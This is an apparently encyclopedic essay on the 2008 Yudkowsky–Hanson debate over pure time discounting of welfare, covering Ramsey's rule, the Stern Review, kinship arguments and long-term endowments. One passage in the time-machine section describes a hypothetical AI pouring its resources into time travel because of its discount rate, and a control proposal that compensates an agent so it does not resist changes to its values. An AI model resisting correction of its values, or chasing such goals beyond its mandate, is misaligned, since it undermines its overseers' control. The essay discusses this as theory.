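# The 2008 Debate Between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on Discounting Future Welfare

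## The exchange and the meaning of a discount rate

A discount rate is a yearly percentage by which someone reduces the value of a cost or benefit because it comes later. Governments and companies routinely apply such rates to money, and few people object. In January 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether to apply them to welfare itself, so that a person's pain or happiness in 2108 would matter less than the same pain or happiness in 2008 just because it comes later. Yudkowsky thought the date makes no difference to how much welfare matters. Hanson replied that people's actions show almost no concern for the distant future, since investing on its behalf would be easy and hardly anyone is eager to do it.

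The choice of discount rate matters more the further ahead a planner looks. At 5 percent a year, the deaths of ten billion people five centuries from now weigh less than one death today, so a planner who accepts that rate has little reason to think about human extinction in later centuries. If the planner rejects the rate, the risk of extinction may dominate their decisions.

### The two posts

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. Some readers knew of him from 2003, when US senators denounced the Policy Analysis Market, his Pentagon-funded project that would have let traders bet on events in the Middle East. He started blogging at Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The blog's several contributors wrote about the errors people make in reasoning and what to do about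 them. Yudkowsky was among the most prolific, posting nearly every day. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, and had no university post.

The exchange began with Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* (2008), posted on 21 January. (Bibliographies sometimes list it under LessWrong, but that site opened in 2009, and his older essays were moved there afterwards.) Earlier the same day he had posted an essay on the Allais paradox, an inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. The next day he posted "Circular Altruism", on whether to make decisions about lives by multiplying numbers or by following one's feelings. MinibearRex (2011) put *Against Discount Rates* up for a group rereading in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates* and summarized it in one sentence as saying that people should not care less about the future than about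 the present. That summary is too blunt, because Yudkowsky concedes in his first sentence that there are several good reasons to count a future benefit for less.

Hanson replied within the month with what he called "a long retort", which later commenters cite as "For Discount Rates". The post's URL contains "protecting-acro", which looks like the cut-off start of an earlier title. That would fit the opening, in which a billionaire must decide how to protect different parts of the globe from asteroids. In 2013, *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quoted another passage, about investing for people 12,000 years from now, without giving the post's title or any date beyond "five years ago".

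In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a much longer dispute on the same blog about how suddenly machine intelligence might improve, and they later collected those posts in a book. The discounting exchange consists of one post from each of them and the comments underneath.

### Pure and instrumental discounting

The pure discount rate, which economists also call pure time preference, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. A zero discounter has a pure discount rate of zero and so counts equal welfare equally at any date. Yudkowsky sides with the zero discounter, and in his post he attacks only pure discounting. He sets aside inflation, the opportunity cost of other investments, and catastrophes that might destroy the resources or the people who would have used them. He adds in a closing note that he has nothing against Treasury bonds.

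Yudkowsky sets aside instrumental discounting, which gives a future benefit less weight for reasons other than its date. Suppose a donor offers a medical charity either $100 now or $100 in ten years. If prices rise 3 percent a year, the later $100 will buy only about $74 worth of medicine at today's prices. If the charity could earn 4 percent a year above inflation, $100 received now would grow to about $148 in today's money by the time the later payment arrived. And if the donor has a 2 percent chance of going bankrupt each year, the charity has only about an 82 percent chance of receiving the later payment. These are all good reasons to take the money now, but none of them implies that a patient in ten years matters less than a patient today.

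The following example removes all of those factors to isolate pure discounting. Two strangers will each have a migraine, one this afternoon and the other in thirty years. Both migraines are certain, neither has further effects, and a doctor has one pill that would work equally well for either. If the migraines are equally bad, a doctor with a pure discount rate of zero has no reason to prefer either patient. A doctor with a pure discount rate of 5 percent a year treats this afternoon's migraine, and would still do so if the later one were four times as bad.

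Catastrophes need the most care because discounting for the risk of one can involve the same arithmetic as a pure discount rate. A planner who thinks a project has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year multiplies its expected benefit by 0.99 for each year of delay, and so does someone who sees no risk of destruction but has a pure discount rate of 1 percent. If engineers strengthen a dam and lower its yearly chance of destruction, the planner should give its later benefits more weight, but a pure discount rate would stay the same. A planner who estimates the odds of survival and then discounts the result again "for uncertainty" may also count the same danger twice.

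### The arithmetic

Exponential discounting means multiplying the weight of welfare by the same factor for every year of delay. With a pure discount rate d and a delay of t years:

weight = (1 − d)^t

At 5 percent, welfare one year away has 0.95 of its full weight, welfare two years away has 0.9025, and welfare ten years away has about 0.60. Small differences in the rate turn into enormous ones over long periods:

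| Pure discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 percent | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 5 percent | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10^−23 |

The choice between a d of 0.1 percent and 1 percent hardly matters for a ten-year project, but over a thousand years it changes the answer by a factor of about 8,500.

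Economists usually write the formula differently, dividing by (1 + d)^t. At 5 percent over a century, dividing by 1.05 a year makes one person's welfare today worth that of about 131 people then. Multiplying by 0.95 a year makes it worth that of 168.9 people, which Yudkowsky gives as 168. Both figures are correct. Multiplying by 0.95 is the same as dividing by roughly 1.0526, so Yudkowsky's 5 percent is 5.26 percent in the economists' convention. The gap widens with time, and after four centuries the two results differ by a factor of about 2.7. This doesn't affect the dispute, but readers who check the sums with the economists' formula will get different figures from Yudkowsky's.

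Besides being convenient, an exponential curve keeps preferences consistent over time. The ratio between the weights of two dates depends only on the number of years between them, so someone who prefers a large benefit in 2031 to a small one in 2030 will still prefer it as both dates approach. Other curves can produce time inconsistency, in which a person's preference between two dated options reverses only because time has passed.

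### Why an interest rate is not a pure discount rate

It is tempting to read the pure discount rate off the market. If people want $1.05 next year in return for a dollar today, then surely they value next year 5 percent less. One of the commenters under Yudkowsky's post argued more or less this. The trouble with it comes out in the Ramsey rule, which goes back to work by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

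r = δ + η × g

*Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates* (Kelleher and Wagner 2018) describes how the rule relates four quantities. The consumption discount rate, r, is the rate at which an extra dollar's worth of consumption loses value with each year of delay. The pure discount rate is δ (delta), and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar gives them half as much welfare when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

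Suppose δ is 1 percent, η is 1 and growth is 2 percent, which makes r 3 percent. Next year people will be 2 percent richer, so an extra dollar will do them about 2 percent less good. The evaluator then discounts that good by another 1 percent because it comes a year later. After a century of such growth, people consume about seven times as much and an extra dollar does them about a seventh of the good, so an evaluator with a δ of zero would value it at about 14 cents. With δ at 1 percent, pure discounting divides that by 2.7, which leaves about 5 cents. So even someone who thinks that people in 2108 matter exactly as much as people in 2008 will discount their dollars heavily, provided that they are richer.

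Our descendants might not be richer than we are. Kelleher and Wagner warn that economists often use the growth of output in place of the growth of consumption, and that this shortcut fails for climate change, which makes the two grow at different rates. If consumption shrank by 1 percent a year, and δ and η stayed the same as before, r would be zero, and a dollar for those poorer descendants would count as much as a dollar now.

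Inferring δ from a market rate is harder, because the rule is one equation with three unknowns on its right-hand side. With growth at 2 percent, an r of 5 percent fits a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1, a δ of 1 percent and an η of 2, or a δ of 0 and an η of 2.5. Actual interest rates also include allowances for inflation and default. Even if someone could extract δ, it would measure how impatient savers are about their own consumption. Using it to decide how one generation should treat another is a further step, and a moral one. In 2007 the legal scholar Douglas Kysar objected to justifications for discounting that start from observed time preference. His example was the economist Robert Hahn, who had written that discount rates are necessary because consumers would rather have a dollar's worth of a good today than next year.

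### The argument before 2008

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the question was old in economics. Ramsey had called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, and the philosopher Derek Parfit published "Against the Social Discount Rate", which went through the usual reasons for discounting and argued that each supports something other than a social discount rate. For example, forecasts about the far future are less reliable, but that is a reason to discount unreliable forecasts, and forecasts do not become unreliable at a steady percentage a year. Yudkowsky's opening concession follows the same reasoning.

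In 1994 the philosopher John Broome made a related distinction between discounting commodities and discounting well-being, which Broome called pure discounting. An economist who discounts future grain may not disagree with a philosopher who refuses to discount future lives. Hanson had already discussed discounting in October 2000 with the programmer Hal Finney and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in life extension and other future technology.

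Meanwhile, governments needed specific discount rates. The legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell cite US guidance from 2003 that suggested agencies use both 3 percent and 7 percent. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3 percent and about $1,150 at 7 percent. Sherwood (2007), writing as a non-economist in *Discounting and uncertainty*, reported that most economists agreed that society should discount but could not agree on the rate.

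The disagreement became a public quarrel after the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern used a δ of 0.1 percent, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, which gives an r of 1.4 percent. The Yale economist William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which with growth of about 2 percent gives an r of 5.5 percent. Preventing a million dollars of climate damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

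The dispute is less about impatience than people often suggest. Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates come from δ, and the rest comes from η and g. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that even Stern's 0.1 percent was an estimate of the yearly chance that humanity dies out, not a measure of impatience. It implies about a 90 percent chance of getting through a century. In the vocabulary above, Stern was a zero discounter with a loss rate. *Stern versus Tol on climate change* (2007) reproduced a different complaint, from the climate economist Richard Tol, that Stern's discount rate was lower than the Treasury's official recommendation. That is a fair point about procedure, but Treasury guidance can hardly settle whether later people matter less.

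Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, largely accepted a δ near zero but showed that Stern's numbers could imply an implausibly high savings rate. In a simple economy where capital returns 4 percent a year and all growth comes from saving, growth equals the share of income saved times 4 percent. With r at 4 percent, δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, the Ramsey rule gives an ideal growth rate of 3.9 percent, which would require people to save 97.5 percent of their income. Dasgupta proposed a higher η. At 3, the ideal savings rate falls to about a third, because extra consumption counts for less when it goes to richer descendants, even if their welfare is not discounted.

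Kysar argued that absurdities of this kind count in favour of discounting only if society has already agreed to run itself by a mathematical optimisation procedure, and that whether it should do so was the question at issue. That answer suits a critic of cost-benefit analysis, but it was of little use to Yudkowsky, who that same week was urging readers to do the multiplication and accept the result.

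## Yudkowsky's cases: clean water, Giordano Bruno and the time machine

In Yudkowsky's first case, one poor family lacks clean water in 2008 and a similar family lacks it in 2009. Someone with a pure discount rate of 5 percent has to think that supplying 95 families in 2008 does as much good as supplying 100 in 2009. This looked to Yudkowsky like "pure discrimination", comparable to valuing a family less because of its race.

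The comparison works only if the date is the sole difference between the families, and readers kept introducing others. In a later thread on LessWrong, one commenter held that an official in 2007 should care more about the 2008 family, if only because the official will have another year to worry about 2009. That is a sensible way to order one's work, but it is instrumental discounting. Another commenter then specified that the official can supply water for exactly one of the two years, won't get a second chance, and knows that neither family's hardship will carry over into later years. Under those conditions, this commenter was indifferent between the families. A discounter who still favors the 2008 family can give only the date as a reason.

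A commenter on the original post suggested that people change over time, so perhaps 1 percent of a dollar due next year goes to a slightly different person. That might excuse a little impatience about one's own money, but it doesn't apply to the official in the water case, who belongs to neither family.

### Paying to change one's mind

Yudkowsky's second case is about the shape of the discount curve. In 2008 a person pays a dollar to ensure they get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010. In 2009 they pay another dollar to get B after all. Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but suppose B is worth 100 units of welfare and A is worth 140, and the person divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + t. This gives a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

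| | B, in 2010 | A, in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Value seen from 2008 | 33.3 | 35 |
| Value seen from 2009 | 50 | 46.7 |

If B was what the person would have got anyway, they have spent two dollars to end up where they started. Someone who discounts exponentially at 5 percent never does this, because A always has 0.95 of B's weight, so they prefer A in both years.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky had made this sound worse than it is. The selves of 2008 and 2009 have different goals, but so do any two people, and they can strike a bargain or one can make a commitment that a third party enforces. The double payment also assumes that the 2008 self can't foresee the reversal. If the 2008 self knows that the 2009 self can reverse the choice, it has no reason to pay the dollar. That seems right, though the 2008 self would still pay something for a contract that locked in A, which an exponential discounter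 wouldn't need.

Yudkowsky also overstated his case when he claimed that any discount curve except the exponential leads to preference reversals. This is true of people who apply the same curve afresh every year, counting from the present, but not of someone who in 2008 fixes a weight for each calendar year and never revises it. The weights could be 0.9 for 2010, 0.3 for 2011 and 0.29 for 2012, which is far from exponential, and the person would still never reverse a preference, because the ratio between any two years' weights stays the same. The economist Paul Samuelson's standard model excludes this possibility by giving an agent one discount function for life. Lattimore and Hutter object to that restriction in *General Time Consistent Discounting* because they think a function that changes with age describes humans better.

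Another commenter pointed out that an agent able to rewrite its own goals would want to fix its weights in this way. It would replace the moving "now" in its discount function with the date of the rewrite, so that its later selves would keep serving the priorities it had on that date.

### One victim now or 168 later

Exponential discounting avoids the reversals, so Yudkowsky's next case is about its other consequences. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, preventing the torture of one person today is worth the torture of 168 people in a century. One person today outweighs a googol (10^100) people after 4,489.1 years, which is the natural logarithm of a googol, 230.26, divided by the yearly decline in the logarithm of the weight, 0.05129. The crossover therefore falls in the 4,490th year, as Yudkowsky said.

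Few people seem willing to go that far, even among those who discount. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, describes a 2003 survey in which Shane Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324. This implies about 3.2 future lives for each present one and a pure discount rate of roughly 1.2 percent, if respondents were considering only time, which they may not have been. Frederick worried that they doubted the later lives would really be saved, and that the question itself suggested future lives should count for less. In the same survey, 64 percent judged a death from pollution next year and one a hundred years from now to be equally bad.

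### Giordano Bruno

Yudkowsky then reversed the trade so that discounting counted against his readers, using the example of Giordano Bruno, the philosopher burned at the stake in Rome in 1600. Over the 408 years to 2008, a rate of 5 percent makes Bruno's life worth 0.95^−408, or 1,226,786,652, of the readers' lives. (Yudkowsky first gave a figure of over 12 billion, which had an extra digit, and corrected it after a commenter redid the calculation.) Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wouldn't burn that many people alive today to save Bruno doesn't have a pure discount rate of 5 percent.

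A different commenter found this too easy to accept because the victim was Bruno, and saw the point only after imagining saving a random peasant from pneumonia in 1600. Another guessed that one person in 1600 might be worth about 6,000 people now, since the extra work that person did would have compounded into resources that saved many lives later. That is a reason to value what the person produces, but it doesn't make their pain matter more.

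The most detailed objection was to the 5 percent rate. The commenter argued that this is a nominal interest rate, and that inflation, which doesn't apply to lives or clean water, accounts for about 3 percent of it. The remaining 2 percent has to cover the risk of default and the inconvenience of tying up money. The commenter added that a Roman in 1600 had good reason to distrust a promise due in 2008, given the foreign occupations, Mussolini and the chance of a nuclear war. The commenter thought a dollar in hand could fairly have been worth tens of thousands of promised dollars, which corresponds to a loss rate of 2 to 3 percent a year.

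All of this is reasonable as an account of interest rates, but it helps Yudkowsky, because neither inflation nor default was ever part of pure discounting. It also undercuts the commenter's own opening claim, that interest rates reveal how much people prefer the present. Where the objection does bite is on the size of the number:

| Pure discount rate | People in 2008 equal to one person in 1600 | Years until one person outweighs a billion |
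|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,226,786,652 | 404 |
| 2 percent | about 3,800 | 1,026 |
| 1 percent | about 60 | 2,062 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.5 | about 20,700 |

A lower rate delays this result but doesn't prevent it. Giving What We Can's *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* (2013) makes the same comparison over a longer period. Tutankhamun died about 3,300 years ago, so the answer is yes at a rate of just over 0.6 percent. The post came out of a report written with the philosopher Toby Ord. The report accepted the usual rates of 3 to 7 percent for financial assets but rejected them for health and other gains in welfare.

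### The time machine

Yudkowsky wrote his post because of a conversation with Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Shulman had argued that an AI with a 5 percent pure discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend all its resources on attempting time travel, perhaps by hunting for wormholes that open into the past. Moving a benefit back by t years multiplies its weight by 0.95^−t. If the AI could carry a benefit back 4,490 years, a one-in-a-googol chance of success would be worth about as much as the same benefit for certain today. If it could get back to the Big Bang, the multiplier would be a 1 followed by about 307 million zeros, which only a probability of practically zero could cancel.

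Unlike the earlier cases, the Bruno case and the time machine depend on past welfare counting for more the further back it is. If 2009 counts for 5 percent less than 2008, then 2007 must count for about 5 percent more. A discounter can reject this and say that the weights apply only to the future. Or welfare could count for less the further it is from the present in either direction. Hanson suggested in the comments that people's actual concern follows roughly this pattern. Some of the dead wanted future generations to remember and revere them, and the living could do so without a time machine, but mostly they don't.

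A discounter can avoid the Bruno case by refusing to extend the discount curve into the past, but must still prefer one person in 2008 to 1,226,786,652 people in 2416. The Bruno case puts people in 2008 on the discounted side of the same trade. Yudkowsky thought discounting was easier to believe in for people who happened to be "king of the hill".

The time machine problem is harder to get rid of, because today's future will one day be the past. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a proposal for controlling AI systems, gives the example of an agent that has a discount rate of 10 percent and puts the chance of time travel at 0.1 percent. After about 70 years, welfare has only around 0.1 percent of its original weight. From then on, the agent's best plan by its original weights is to look for a way back in time. With a discount rate of 5 percent, this happens after about 135 years.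 This holds even if the agent gives no weight to events before its starting date, as long as it keeps its original weights, which time consistency requires.

The proposed solution is to keep moving the cut-off. At each moment, the designers erase or shrink the value that the agent gives to the past, and compensate the agent so that it doesn't resist the change. This doesn't stop the agent from building helpers that could study time travel and bring resources back to the present. The agent's preferences would also be inconsistent over time, because the agent of 2008 would want its successor in 2108 to build a time machine, and the successor would see no point in building one. But a human discounter in a world without time machines never has to act on that disagreement, and so loses nothing by ignoring the past.

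Readers of both pieces disputed the probability. One thought 0.1 percent was hundreds of orders of magnitude too high. The proposal's author replied that exponential shrinkage would eventually overtake any such figure, and guessed that a hundred orders of magnitude might take another 10,000 years. At 10 percent a year, it takes only about 2,200 years. Another reader objected that one more hour spent looking for time travel is not worth as much as discovering it, and that other work might bring the discovery closer. This is a fair point about method, but an agent that builds up its economy first so that it can look for wormholes later is still organising everything around that search.

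The most important objections turn the argument against the zero discounter. Resources can grow, so even someone who counts all welfare equally would like to have them earlier. At 5 percent growth, 408 extra years would multiply a fortune by about 440 million. One commenter cheerfully accepted this, and thought a genuine altruist should spend heavily on a time machine if it could eliminate the loss from waiting. But if the machine couldn't carry resources, and could only move one happy afternoon from a person in 2008 to a person in 1600, the zero discounter would see no gain in using it. A discounter whose curve extends into the past would value the move at more than a billion happy afternoons. Both might therefore build a time machine, but only the discounter would want one just to move welfare to an earlier date.

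The other reversal is more damaging. A commenter asked whether an AI with no discount rate would have an infinite incentive to escape the universe before it runs down, however poor the odds, and compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates someone's decisions. An AI with a 5 percent rate would ignore that payoff because it is billions of years away. Both agents are therefore open to absurd long shots, the discounter to those in the past and the zero discounter to those in the future. A rule that protects the zero discounter, such as a limit on how much any outcome can count or a refusal to act on minute probabilities, would also protect the discounter. The time machine is therefore the weakest of Yudkowsky's cases as an argument for a zero rate.

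### Loyalty to nearer generations

Yudkowsky's charge of discrimination assumes that a discounter ranks people by how much they matter. Parents who feed their own children first don't think other children matter less, and several writers have tried to defend discounting on similar grounds. Lloyd, one of this minority, quotes Ord's description of philosophers as "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive pure discount rate.

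In 2010 a LessWrong user sketched a simple version, admitting to having invented it that day. People owe most to those around them, and the duty falls by about 30 percent with each later generation. The user's reasoning was that the next generation has only us to look after it, while distant ones have many generations in between, who will understand their problems better. With generations of 25 to 30 years, this is a rate of 1.2 to 1.4 percent a year. After ten generations a person counts for about a thirty-fifth, and one reply was that there might by then be more than 35 times as many minds to care about. Another was to ask why anyone should owe more to a neighbour than to four of her great-grandchildren. At 30 percent a generation, the four together count for about 1.4 neighbours, so nobody would owe the neighbour more. Much of the sketch's reasoning is instrumental, because it concerns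 who is best placed to help. It also assumes that each generation can repair what the last one neglected.

Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, makes the case more carefully. The usual objection, which he takes from the philosopher Simon Caney, is that someone's place in time can't give them a lower moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status. He argues that the next generation are our children and later generations are more distant relatives, so we may give later generations gradually less weight.

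Derek Parfit had pointed out that kinship only adds to the concern people owe to everyone. The addition can shrink to nothing, but a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen uses this limit to test actual discount rates. Discounting at 1.5 percent for 500 years means preferring one of us to 1,710 descendants, which is acceptable only to someone who would also prefer one of us to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds that too clannish and suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below about 1/500 of ours.

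Kinship also doesn't justify discounting in the clean-water case, because the families of 2008 and 2009 belong to the same generation and neither group is related to the official. Mogensen recognizes the general problem that, for many people in rich countries, the present and future poor abroad are equally strangers, and answers it by taking the standpoint of everyone now alive. All later people will be descendants of this group, so none of them are strangers to it. That standpoint may suit a climate treaty, but it still gives no reason to put the families of 2008 ahead of those of 2009.

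Lloyd defends a view that does apply to the clean-water case. According to Robust Temporalism, as he calls it, nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save, whoever the people are. In his main example, a woman trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 people of a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would save the 5,000. This informal evidence supports only a small discount rate. Any rate above about 0.26 percent a year is enough to favour the first town, whereas at 5 percent she should save the first town even if the second had 180,000 people.

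Lloyd argues that nearness in time matters because people who live close together in time can still influence most of the same events and so share a moral burden, much as citizens of one country do. This gives a discounter a principled reason to leave out the past, since nobody now can have a duty to prevent the Second World War. That reason would no longer hold if a time machine let people change the past. Lloyd admits that he can't yet define how far two people's futures overlap. If the future is very long, the seventy years that separate the two towns are a tiny part of it, and the overlap looks nearly complete.

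Both philosophers face a further difficulty, because an official who favoured families of his own race could also call it loyalty and deny that he thought less of anyone else. Calling a preference partiality doesn't clear it of discrimination unless the relationship justifies partiality. Kinship has a good claim to do so, much stronger than that of living in the same decade. Lloyd says that a full account of which relationships qualify is beyond the scope of his paper.

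Lloyd and Mogensen both side with Yudkowsky against exponential discounting. Lloyd thinks no delay could justify saving one person today over a billion people later, so on his view the weight given to future lives must level off above zero. That makes the duty to save time-inconsistent, which he accepts. He imagines a man who endows a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, while knowing that he will one day be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. The man has reason to tie up the money now to protect it from his later obligations. Mogensen adds that successive generations are different people, and that people are not irrational just because their grandchildren disagree with them. But because the weight stays above zero, a large enough population in the far future could dominate decisions made today, as Mogensen concedes.

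## Hanson's cases: the asteroid deflector and the 12,000-year investment

Hanson begins his reply with a case about places instead of dates. A multi-billionaire wants to build an asteroid deflector to benefit mankind, but a limited budget means it will be imperfect. Pushing an asteroid away from one place may make it more likely to hit another, so the billionaire has to decide how much protection to give each part of the globe. Hanson measures the protection at a place X by a number, P, which is roughly how much the deflector lowers the chance that an impact there pushes some physical effect, such as the temperature, past a set threshold.

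Someone who values everyone equally wouldn't choose the same P for every place. Lowering the risk by one in a million saves ten lives on average in a city of ten million, but only a thousandth of a life on an island of a thousand. A billionaire who protects the city first doesn't necessarily value the islanders' lives less. Similarly, a planner who spends less on people in 2500 than on people in 2030 may simply doubt that the money will reach the later group. Yudkowsky's clean-water case rules out such reasons by making the date the only difference.

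### A googol to one

Later writers took up the post's argument about investment. Hanson thought people in the distant future were "ridiculously easy to help". Money that earns 2 percent a year for 12,000 years grows by a factor of about 1.6 × 10^103. Even with one chance in a thousand that the recipients exist and get the money, the expected return is about a googol times the investment. Yet hardly anyone invests this way. In the passage that *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes, Hanson asks how people who aren't eager to invest like this can claim to care "the tiniest bit" about the distant future. He suspected that those who worry about the distant future want to control it rather than enrich it, and hope that people then will celebrate their foresight.

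The multiplication is right, but the 1 in 1,000 is generous. One commenter called it a "Dirty Math Trick" to compound the interest for 12,000 years and then apply the risk only once. Spread over the whole period, a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivery means a loss rate of about 0.058 percent a year. With a return r, a yearly loss rate h and a wait of t years:

expected return = ((1 + r) × (1 − h))^t

| Yearly loss rate | Chance of lasting 12,000 years | Expected return on $1 at 2 percent |
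|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.3 | 5 × 10^102 |
| 0.058 percent | 0.001 | about a googol |
| 0.5 percent | 8 × 10^−27 | 10^77 |
| 1 percent | 4 × 10^−53 | 7 × 10^50 |
| 1.96 percent | 6 × 10^−104 | 1 |
| 4.5 percent | 10^−240 | 2 × 10^−137 |

The same commenter offered the 1 percent row as a refutation, because at that loss rate the fund has almost no chance of surviving. But the payoff is so large that the expected return is still about 10^51 times the original investment. The expected gain disappears only when the annual loss rate reaches 1.96 percent, where each year's risk cancels each year's interest.

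### How long endowments last

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who joined the 2013 thread, thought the true rate was much higher. Gwern cited an estimate that 99 percent of businesses and organizations die each century, which works out to 4.5 percent a year. Founders across the Islamic world set up many thousands of waqfs, or perpetual charitable endowments, but very few survive. Gwern knew of no endowed temple or hospital from the Greco-Roman world that had survived. Wealth can also endanger an institution, as when the Crown seized the property of the Catholic Church, which had owned about a quarter of England. A fund can shrink even without a disaster. By Gwern's estimate, the estate of Wellington R. Burt lost about 75 percent of its real value in the hands of trustees, during almost a century of American growth.

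Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, disputed this reading of the record. The founders of many failed charities may never have meant them to be permanent. The failures also weren't independent, since one conquest can destroy every waqf in a region. If the chance of conquest is 0.5 percent each year, a new waqf has about a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But if its founder had split it into a billion tiny waqfs and they all fell together, a historian who counted each as a separate failure might put the odds of lasting that long below one in a billion. Trammell also questioned whether larger funds run a greater risk of expropriation.

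Gwern answered that nobody founds a monastery expecting it to close in a century or two, and that Islamic law didn't allow temporary waqfs. Gwern has the stronger argument about the founders' intentions. Trammell is right that a thousand closures in one conquest are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to a thousand. But the waqfs existed in many countries over many centuries, so they went through more than one conquest.

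A dollar grows to 10^77 at the rate in Trammell's example and shrinks to nothing at Gwern's. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* cites the same 0.5 percent, from Anders Sandberg, as the yearly chance that a nation ceases to exist. Most institutions don't last as long as nations, though one built to last might outlive its country. A reader objected that the piece leaves out partial seizures of a fund's assets, and the objection seems right. At 2 percent a fund doubles every 35 years, so a government that took half of it every 35 years would cancel its growth.

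Another commenter in the 2013 thread thought that uncertainty about the loss rate favours Hanson. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the rate is 4.5 percent and a 1 percent chance that it is 0.01 percent, perhaps because, in the commenter's example, patient immortals run a stable world government. The average rate of 4.46 percent would wipe out the fund, but the average outcome is about 5 × 10^100, nearly all of it from the unlikely safe world. The commenter cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who used similar reasoning to argue that uncertain discount rates should fall over time.

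This works only if a safe world stays safe. If one of the two rates were picked at random each year, the fund would in effect face a constant rate of 4.46 percent. Gwern also objected that reasoning from the luckiest case is a Pascalian wager. The payoff of 10^102 fits that description, although a 1 percent chance is much higher than such wagers usually involve. There are also good reasons to think that nobody could ever collect that payoff.

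### Limits on the payoff

A reader under Hanson's post calculated that $10^50 would buy a ball of gold about 10^14 light years wide. The reader seems to have mistaken metres for light years. At $1,000 an ounce, the ball would be about 7 × 10^13 metres across, less than a hundredth of a light year, but it would still weigh about as much as a thousand Milky Ways. The objection still holds after the correction, because a googol dollars' worth of gold would outweigh all the ordinary matter in the observable universe by more than forty orders of magnitude. Another reader wondered whether this would one day be listed with Lord Kelvin's mistaken predictions about what science could never do.

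Hanson later accepted a limit of this kind. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes his book *The Age of Em*, in which he calls growth by a factor of 10^3000 over the next million years physically impossible. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would grow by that factor in about 350,000 years. The limit probably comes much sooner. According to *Most important century*, the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain current growth for another 10,000 years.

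Hanson doesn't need the full 12,000 years, though. A thousand years at 2 percent a year multiplies a gift by about 400 million, and an annual loss rate of 1 percent still leaves a factor of about 17,000. He replied to the reader with the gold that interest rates need not equal growth rates, so a fund could grow even if the economy didn't. But a fund can't outgrow the economy forever either. If someone puts $1,000 into a world economy of $80 trillion, and the fund grows at 2 percent while the economy grows at 1, the fund will own everything after about 2,550 years and can then grow no faster than the economy.

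Benjamin Franklin tried something similar over 200 years. In 1785 a French author mocked American optimism with a satire about "Fortunate Richard", who leaves money to grow for 500 years before it goes to charity. Franklin liked the idea enough to leave £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston for two centuries. *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, a later post by Hanson, gives the results. By 1990 Philadelphia had $2.3 million and Boston $5 million, which after inflation meant growth by factors of 35 and 76, or 1.8 and 2.2 percent a year. (Franklin's will had the cities spend much of the money after the first hundred years, so these figures understate what the funds earned.)

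The returns look much poorer compared with the growth in incomes. One reader converted £1,000 in Franklin's day into modern money using unskilled wages and got more than $2 million. By that measure, Philadelphia's fund had hardly grown. As a share of the American economy, the original £1,000 was equivalent to about $380 million, so both funds had shrunk by about 99 percent relative to the economy. The reader thought Franklin might have done more good by spending the money immediately.

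Richer recipients also get less welfare from each dollar. Hanson discussed this problem with Toby Ord in the comments on the 2008 post. A later commenter, a non-utilitarian who sided with utilitarians on this issue, judged that it wasn't fatal. Hanson answered that some future people could be about as rich as people today even if the average was much higher. His "default reference scenario" was a future in which people exist, have comparable wealth and usually pay their debts.

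Investing a gift for 12,000 years could make it do more good or less, depending partly on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Suppose the fund earns 2 percent a year while incomes grow at 1 percent. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, the gift would do about 10^51 times as much good after 12,000 years as it would today. If the dollar does only a quarter as much good for someone twice as rich, the gift would do less than a third as much good as it would today.

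Under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate minus the allowance for growing wealth equals savers' own pure discount rate. So before losses, the welfare value of an invested gift grows only at that rate. This is close to the core of Trammell's case for waiting, which relies on beneficiaries who discount their own future or care too little about their descendants. If nobody discounted future welfare, people would keep saving until returns fell and Hanson's bargain disappeared.

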